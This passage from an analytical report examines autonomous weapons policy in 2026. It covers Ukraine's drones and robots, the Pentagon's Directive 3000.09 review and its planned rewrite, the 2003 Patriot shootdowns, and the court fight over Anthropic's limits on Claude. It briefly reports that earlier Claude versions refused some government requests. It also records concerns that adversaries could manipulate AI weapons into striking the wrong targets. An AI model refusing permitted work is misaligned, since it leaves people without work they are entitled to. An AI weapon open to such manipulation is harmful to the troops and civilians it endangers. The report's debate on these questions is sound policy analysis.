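Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from these attacks. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, but Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. The Crimean tests appear to conflict with the ban unless trials are exempt. A ministry rule that isn't backed by law is also easy to change when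 the war is going badly.

Interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in the air, are a likely place for that change because they have little time to act and their targets are machines. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors in which only the last step still needs a human "for now," according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

### Ground robots and Fedorov's "Army of Robots"

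Ukraine uses ground robots mainly to carry supplies forward and bring the wounded back, because FPV drones have made those trips so dangerous for crewed vehicles. The robots completed more than 25,000 such missions in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January. Military Times reports that an operator almost always controls them, usually over Starlink. People also have to recharge, reload and repair them. The Indian Express notes that even after an assault by robots alone, soldiers have to go in and hold the ground.

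On 26 September 2026, at a technology conference in Lviv, Fedorov announced an "Army of Robots" that would eventually replace infantry. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had dismissed him as defence minister in July, and Fedorov had since announced his own defence company, with Alex Karp, the head of the American software firm Palantir, among its first investors. The programme is therefore a private project and does not commit the Ukrainian state. But Fedorov has experience in this field, having started the "Army of Drones" as digital minister in 2022. That programme opened the market to Ukrainian manufacturers and helped to form the first drone strike units.

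He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months (by March 2027) and robots to carry out an assault without infantry within a year (by September 2027). Most of the designs in his AI-generated video, including the humanoids, are not used in combat today.

The programme's website justifies it by saying that Russia copies technologies quickly and puts them into production, so the answer is "not more people on the front lines, but full autonomy", as quoted by NDTV. The video's voiceover, however, says that people control the systems from a safe distance. Both could be true if "full autonomy" means that robots move and work by themselves while a person decides on strikes, but the website does not say so.

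Russia's fast copying, which Fedorov gives as a reason for autonomy, may be a reason against it. If Russia copies drones within weeks, it will presumably try to copy robots too. In the small game described earlier, giving up control was worthwhile only if the lead lasted long enough, and a rival that copies quickly keeps the lead short.

A better argument for Fedorov's position does not depend on Ukraine keeping a lead. Ukraine's worst shortage is of people, and a technology that makes the number of soldiers matter less helps the side with fewer soldiers, even if both sides have it. Ukraine might prefer a war in which both armies send robots to one in which both send infantry. But a war between robots depends on factories, and Russia is ahead there too. Encryption, foreign money and foreign parts might help Ukraine. Fedorov seems to be counting on speed, telling Military Times, "We don't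 have enough time."

### The argument from survival

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, argued for autonomy in an interview with NPR in October 2026. He said that Russia uses the same technologies, and that if it lets AI make decisions in an attack while Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, Ukraine will lose, because software decides in microseconds and human control can take minutes, hours or even days. If Ukraine loses, he said, "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI". Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in autonomy because he sells guidance modules, but his argument could still be right.

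A defender of his view could go further. Ukraine did not start the war, and if defeated it could lose its independence and its people could live under occupation. Refusing autonomous weapons would not keep them off the battlefield, since Russia already uses them. Each human task near the front also puts a Ukrainian soldier in danger, so insisting on human control means more soldiers die, a risk that outsiders who recommend it do not share. And the alternative may be an artillery shell or a mine, neither of which can recognise an ambulance, rather than a careful pilot with a clear picture.

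The survival argument is most convincing for weapons that defend against incoming drones, where seconds matter and a mistake usually destroys a machine. It is much weaker for a strike on a parked truck, where the pilot needs only a few seconds to choose and terminal guidance already achieves most of the possible hits. Azhnyuk's figure of minutes or days must refer to a whole chain of command, since his own company's pilot locked on to a moving car in one short flight. If a slow chain of command is the problem, an army can shorten it without letting a drone make the final decision.

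If accepted without limits, the argument could justify autonomous weapons for almost any state at war. Russian leaders also describe the war as a fight for their country's survival, and few governments at war would admit to having other options. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

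Some Ukrainians closely involved in the drone war share that unease. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, said that "humanity is losing control", though he called this his subjective opinion, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian commander who called such weapons "a risk for the whole world" after the Zaporizhzhia strike. Azhnyuk, however, told NPR that his company's drones are not killer robots but "just sort of calculators", and the head of its test team said that humans select the targets, as a safeguard.

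Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that this safeguard, the human in the loop, is an illusion because operators come under pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. The Patriot crews of 2003 are an example. His objection applies more to software that proposes targets than to a pilot who finds one and then locks on, so it will matter more as modules like ZIR take over the search. Hoskins also thinks that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the same outlet that the rules need to be clearer.

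The choice between terminal guidance and full autonomy can affect whether a soldier is able to surrender. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly given up. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who said he saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. Ukrainian ground robots have also taken Russian prisoners. With terminal guidance, a pilot watching a screen can see raised hands and turn the drone away, at least until it locks onto its target. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters near Bakhmut sent back no picture, and he said everything they saw would be killed.

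## The United States rewrites its rules for approving autonomous weapons

The American rules on autonomous weapons, like Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous drones, come from a defence department rather than a legislature. They are more detailed than Ukraine's ban, and the United States has not had to apply them while fighting off an invasion. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon and what they have to check. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, to update the directive within 90 days.

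### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes it as one of the first initiatives of its kind, on a subject that had until then belonged largely to science fiction. The department reissued it in January 2023 with clearer wording and a working group to support the reviews. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the update and co-wrote the work on the Patriot crews, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and considered both versions inadequate to address the risks.

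The central rule is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, although news reports have often interpreted the rule as a ban. The rule does not require a human in the loop either, according to the Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

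Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any radar it finds in one valley within the next hour. The drone picks the targets, but the commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended must break off or get instructions from an operator. The 1907 one-hour limit on drifting mines rested on the same idea, that a weapon may leave human control if it stays dangerous only briefly.

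### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, twice. The process runs as follows:

1. The army, navy or other branch that wants the weapon works out whether it needs a review. If the branch thinks the weapon is exempt, it has to document that before development and again before fielding.
2. If the weapon is not exempt, the branch sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy before formal development, which begins roughly when engineers have finished a preliminary design.
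3. That under secretary, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the plans. All three must approve.
4. Engineers build and test the weapon.
5. Before troops receive it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman examine it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
6. If the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again.

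The two examinations cover much the same ground, but in the second the officials look for results where they had earlier accepted plans.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that operators can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed reliability, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
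| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings and data |
| Risk to bystanders | The way the weapon selects targets takes account of it | No separate check |
| Operators | No separate check | They know the weapon's limits and can switch its functions on and off |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Full legal review complete |

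The directive requires officials to reduce unintended strikes to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, and it specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The officials decide for themselves what is acceptable. Three of the four are civilian appointees of the president, so the review makes somebody accountable for a weapon, but the decision is not independent.

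Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is in practice. Nine months after the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any lethal autonomous weapons, which the review mainly covers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report on these weapons every year until the end of 2029.

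### Exemptions and the waiver

| Weapons exempt from the senior review | Condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | They have no mode in which the military intends them to select targets |
| Operator-supervised defences of bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles | They fire at objects, not people, to stop sudden or massed attacks |
| Operator-supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles on operations | They fire at objects, not people |
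| Weapons that use neither lethal nor physical force, such as jammers | They act on objects, not people |

An autonomous weapon that targets soldiers always needs the senior review. The exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. All four exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, which matters for drones like the Altius that could run in more than one mode. A weapon designed with an autonomous mode needs the senior review even if its crews normally choose the targets. Commanders may not modify or use an exempt weapon beyond its exemption without asking for approval, but this rule does not make the software block such use.

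In cases of "urgent military need," the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The directive does not define the term, and almost any war would seem to qualify. The waiver does not remove the requirements for testing and legal review. Under a law passed for fiscal year 2026, the department must notify Congress of each waiver.

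The waiver weakens the case for loosening the rules in peacetime. If a rival suddenly fielded a dangerous new weapon, the United States could skip the senior review for a weapon to counter it without changing the rules. The advantage of a waiver over a looser rule is that one official has to request it, another has to grant it, and Congress finds out. But case-by-case waivers may be too slow for a military that expects to need hundreds of new designs a year.

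### What went wrong with the Patriot in 2003

The testing rules are meant to prevent accidents like the Patriot shootdowns mentioned earlier. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

A British board of inquiry reconstructed the first case in a 2004 report. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the crew. The battery sent the aircraft an identification request and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

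The board found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world and were broad enough for an aircraft to meet. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised against generic threats more than spotting false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily check with headquarters.

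Rare errors also become likely when a weapon has enough chances to make them. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units had produced millions of occasions on which a battery might observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such occasions and the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million, an error rate invented for illustration, it would produce two false warnings on average. A test with 10,000 friendly aircraft would show no error 99 times out of 100. The Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, so nearly one warning in five would be false. Crews can therefore be wrong to trust a system that has passed its tests.

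The directive addresses several of these problems. Armed services must train operators to understand a system's limits under realistic conditions, test for unexpected behaviour, and watch for changes in the system's surroundings that call for new tests, such as a sky full of friendly aircraft and nearly empty of enemy missiles. But the check that best fits the Tornado case, whether target selection takes account of bystanders, is part of the senior review, and a Patriot that supervising operators use to defend a base against missiles would be exempt from that review.

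### Replicator and China's numbers

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who approved the 2023 directive, announced a programme called Replicator seven months later. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks presented it as a way to overcome China's biggest advantage, which she called mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people."

The United States believed it was behind in numbers, and it responded to this capability gap by trying to buy more drones through Replicator. It left its approval rules alone. Hicks said the department would stick to its existing policies on autonomy, and one of the programme's first choices was the Switchblade 600, whose operators select the targets.

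The programme had delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands, when its deadline passed in August 2025. That year the Wall Street Journal reported problems with reliability, price and slow production, and with finding software that could control many different drones together. Looser rules on human judgment would have solved none of these problems. But the software problem shows why planners are drawn to autonomy, because thousands of drones with one pilot each would need thousands of pilots. The work later passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command.

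### The targeting manual of April 2026

By January 2026 the Pentagon wanted to become an "AI-first" force. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said in a speech at SpaceX that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Hicks had called for greater numbers to close a gap in numbers, whereas Hegseth was arguing for less caution.

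In April, the Pentagon approved a new edition of the targeting manual quoted earlier, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack, without telling the public. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV, a new chapter on the future warns that rivals' advances "may require" completely autonomous systems. The chapter contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, that is a move from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised weapons, with complete autonomy as a possible further step.

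The manual also keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use, and requires them to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply any. The manual does not order any new weapons, so it matters mainly as a sign of what planners expect. Officers who expect to need autonomous weapons are likely to ask industry for them.

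Britain may be thinking along similar lines. The only evidence here is one line in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item, which mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets in war. It is unclear from that line whether this means software that proposes targets to an officer or a weapon that strikes them by itself. Only the second would be an autonomous weapon, and it would fit poorly with Britain's policy since 2022 that such weapons need "context-appropriate human involvement".

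### Memorandum 11

Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. He says haste is needed because earlier administrations burdened the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He names no competitor and gives no example. Russia's V2U drone fits the description, but it is harder to establish whether China's weapons do.

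American officials used to speak of this more conditionally, as Bob Work did in 2016. As late as March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that officials thought the country "may be compelled" to develop such weapons if competitors did. Trump writes as though competitors have already decided to develop them. A government that believes this has reached the step in the four-step argument where it must decide whether to follow.

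The memorandum does not tell the department to remove people from decisions to strike. The new directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit a general policy that requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while testing AI rigorously and keeping it controllable. Trump defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A swarm that a person can watch and recall would satisfy that definition even if no one approved its individual strikes. The phrase "human oversight" appears only once in the memorandum, in the sentence about competitors.

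According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum makes the chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI. A separate clause on contracts targets companies that restrict how the government uses their AI.

The department must also review the directive every year. CSIS observes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time and ties it to a technology that keeps changing. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave a reason for frequent revision when he told the news site NOTUS that any policy on AI might be outdated within six months, and that its writers must consider what adversaries are doing. But annual revision also gives officials a regular occasion to change the rules in response to new reports about rivals. If they loosen the rules after alarming reports and leave them alone after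 reassuring ones, the rules will become looser over time even when the two kinds of report balance out.

Updating the rules would not necessarily loosen them. In the CSIS report, Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that finds a target and passes it to a weapon, which would bring more systems under the rules. But according to Just Security, the existing definitions work.

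### The risks of a quick rewrite

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to strikes on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American forces. A host country might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego added that an adversary could deliberately cause this by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target.

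In the small game, Gallego's argument means that *c*, the cost of giving up control, is higher for the United States than for its rivals because it fights from other countries' territory. A state in that position can have good reason to keep control even when its rival has given it up. The manipulation he describes would raise *c* further, since the enemy could influence how often accidents happen. The argument is weaker for weapons that operate far from any ally, such as a drone boat in the open Pacific.

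Horowitz was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to put reliability first, and that he and his colleagues had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. Militaries have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, but the Patriot crews had that interest too, and a commander under pressure may prefer an unreliable weapon this month to a reliable one next year.

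Slow reviews are a problem for weapons that learn from data. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that a model in the field benefits from retraining on new battlefield data, but that testing the retrained model can take longer than building the next version. Small changes in the data can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so testers cannot assume that a new version behaves like the old one. If the review begins only when the weapon is ready, engineers must fix any fault it finds and also redo everything they built on top of it.

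They propose starting the review earlier. Military lawyers and operational advisers would work inside defence firms, if the firms chose to have them, and evidence for the review would accumulate while engineers designed the weapon. This would shorten the wait without reducing the checks made in advance. As with any such arrangement, advisers who have helped shape a weapon for two years may find it harder to object to it at the end.

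### Has the department updated the directive?

The deadline was 3 September 2026, and no new version had become public by early December. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force. A week later, Wood and Hamilton described revising the review requirements as one of the remedies under debate.

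The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version without publishing it. The targeting manual was not made public until about two months after its approval. Congress should hear of a change even if the public does not, because a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to describe and explain any modification of the directive to the defense committees within 30 days. For now, the formal rule is the same as before Memorandum 11, so Trump's order is evidence of pressure on the rule but not of a change to it.

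### The Pentagon's defence

Pentagon officials answer criticism by insisting that people remain in charge. One told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Another told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The first statement concerns current practice and may well be accurate, at least if older missile defences with simple software do not count as AI. The second does not match the directive, which sets out how to approve weapons that select their own targets. An official could reconcile the second statement with the directive by counting a person who decides to launch a weapon as "in the loop", but then nearly every weapon, including a sea mine, would have a human in the loop.

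Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, doubts that a human in the loop is enough, as Andrew Hoskins does in the debate over Ukraine's drones. She told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Her point applies even if the Pentagon's defence is true, because an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen would still satisfy that defence.

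The other main argument for autonomous weapons is that they are more accurate. In a 2018 white paper, the US government argued that automating how targets are identified and engaged can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. A more accurate weapon needs fewer shots, and software does not panic or tire. If this is right, it justifies autonomous weapons even without an arms race.

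Ukraine's hit rates give the argument some support, but pilots chose those drones' targets, so the rates don't measure how well software chooses targets. Early in the war with Iran in 2026, American forces struck an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. They had reportedly relied on outdated data that listed the school as a military site. If so, a more accurate weapon would still have hit the school. AI might have helped at an earlier stage by strengthening human control. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag such errors for a person to examine.

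Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that statistical AI can produce very different outputs when its inputs change slightly. Realistic tests are therefore needed to determine whether a particular weapon is more accurate than a human operator. People who support autonomy because it spares civilians have a strong reason to keep the testing rules, but those who support it because a rival is ahead have a reason to shorten them.

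### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The department has already sped up approval for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed the memorandum on delay mentioned earlier, and in November he issued a corrected copy, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Directive 3000.09 requires three officials to approve a weapon before it can go forward, whereas the counter-drone memorandum requires officials to justify a refusal. Anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must give signed reasons, which go to a joint task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. ExecutiveGov also reports that the memorandum allows interim approvals for systems whose tests indicate low or manageable risk, and bars repeating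 a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk.

Many counter-drone weapons would fall under the exemption for operator-supervised defences, because they protect bases and fire at machines. Much of the remaining advance control over these weapons comes from safety and legal reviews, which Hegseth wants done faster. Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to assess a net gun, but it is a short time to assess software that has to tell a hostile drone from a small civilian aircraft.

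The memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise compromises to safety, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Sharing test results between services saves time without losing any control if the weapon faces similar conditions in both. The Patriot case suggests this is worth checking, since a system tested against one pattern of air traffic may meet a very different one.

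### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, two days after signing the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that he justified the command by citing lessons from Ukraine, above all the need for a system that adapts quickly. A preparatory team called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together in short cycles of trial and improvement.

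Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army defeated the French with the longbow in 1415. The name likens the United States, which has the world's largest military budget, to the smaller side. Hicks also presented the United States as the smaller side when she spoke of China's mass. Vincent notes that France later won the war.

A memorandum of 30 November set the next deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

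| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct them to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on powers over purchasing and personnel |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a four-star commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Trump could create the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the independent budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may require legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command in its bill, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is uncertain. The project's leaders write that Hegseth can delegate the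 powers he already has if Congress does not act.

The command could affect human control through testing. Its stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly, and the Senate committee's version would also have authority over operational tests. A separate Pentagon office now sets standards for those tests and evaluates the results for the largest programmes. A command that urgently needs a weapon and also judges whether it works has a motive to pass it. But soldiers who will depend on the weapon may be its harshest testers, and Ukraine's drone units improved their equipment by working closely with its makers.

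In the Dutch simulation, faster procurement was the change that helped the leading state without removing anyone from a decision to strike, and the same could be true in the United States. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the department, so until Hegseth's officials change it, the new command will need two rounds of approval for any autonomous weapon that isn't exempt, or a waiver that will be reported to Congress.

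## Resistance in the United States: a supplier, Congress and the auditors

The Pentagon wrote its own directive on autonomous weapons, so it can loosen the rules. In 2026 three outside groups tried to limit how the Pentagon uses AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee drafted a law on human control. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether the Pentagon was following its own guidelines.

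### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed more uses than the commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

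The limits existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see how people use it. At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic to work on top-secret projects and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

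The clause would leave limits on autonomous weapons to the government, so it would cover any weapon that passes the senior review. If the Pentagon later relaxed its directive, the clause would cover more weapons without new negotiation.

### Each side's case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email to Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the officials who conduct the senior review. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

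That argument would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", a reason that may last longer. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do.

The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its product. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that a supplier would never have a veto over the department. Three days later he publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. A company that forbids one lawful use today could also forbid another next year, after the armed forces had come to depend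 on its product.

Thayer (2026) makes the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of something the military relies on.

As an example of that uncertainty, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, but for a commander under attack, calling a supplier would be even slower than the forms of human control armies already complain about.

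Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned a rival's weapons when they announced the ban on Anthropic. Hegseth had called military AI a race in January, and that view probably made him less patient with a supplier's conditions. But his argument against the company was about authority, so the dispute is only indirect evidence that fear of falling behind weakens human control.

### Was Anthropic right about reliability?

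The Pentagon's arguments partly support Anthropic. In the memorandum that justified the blacklisting, Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and described Claude as a black box that could contain hidden biases. Government lawyers later conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, which would mean that the models replacing it are no easier to trust with a decision to kill.

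A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the senior review exists to judge reliability. Anthropic knows how its models fail but not the weapon, the mission or the safeguards involved. The strength of this reply depends on how strict the review is, which outsiders cannot see.

The refusal was also narrower than it may seem, because Claude is a large language model, whereas the drones in Ukraine that pick their own targets run image-recognition software on small onboard computers. In her account of the negotiations, Judge Lin mentions no specific autonomous weapon that the Pentagon wanted to build with Claude.

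Meanwhile the armed forces could use Claude in war as long as people chose the targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that they used it in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and on the first day of the war with Iran. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and on the officials behind it, because nobody had updated the data. Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented that mistake.

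### The blacklisting

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that a company can hardly be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

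Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even outside defence.

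On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two laws. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later, in California over one notice and in Washington over the other.

### Why two courts disagreed

| | California, Judge Lin (27 August 2026) | Washington appeals court, 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
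| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Section 4713, on purchasing across the government |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate it |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
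| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, explains that the second law is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law's definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other law.

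The judges also emphasised different facts. Katsas noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would build in more. Lin stressed that the two disputed limits were only contractual and that an installed model cannot change. Both can be right, because Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use but does train the next one. Training affects what a model refuses to do, and earlier versions of Claude had refused some government requests, such as work with intercepted material describing violence. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, which should catch most new refusals.

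The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). By the majority's logic, a company that sold trucks to the army with an openly advertised speed limiter might also be a supply chain risk.

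The war with Iran weakened the courts as a check. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges who defer more in wartime give a government more freedom at the time when the pressure to drop human control is likely to be strongest.

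The case is still open. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the full court on 18 November not to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

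### Other suppliers and Memorandum 11

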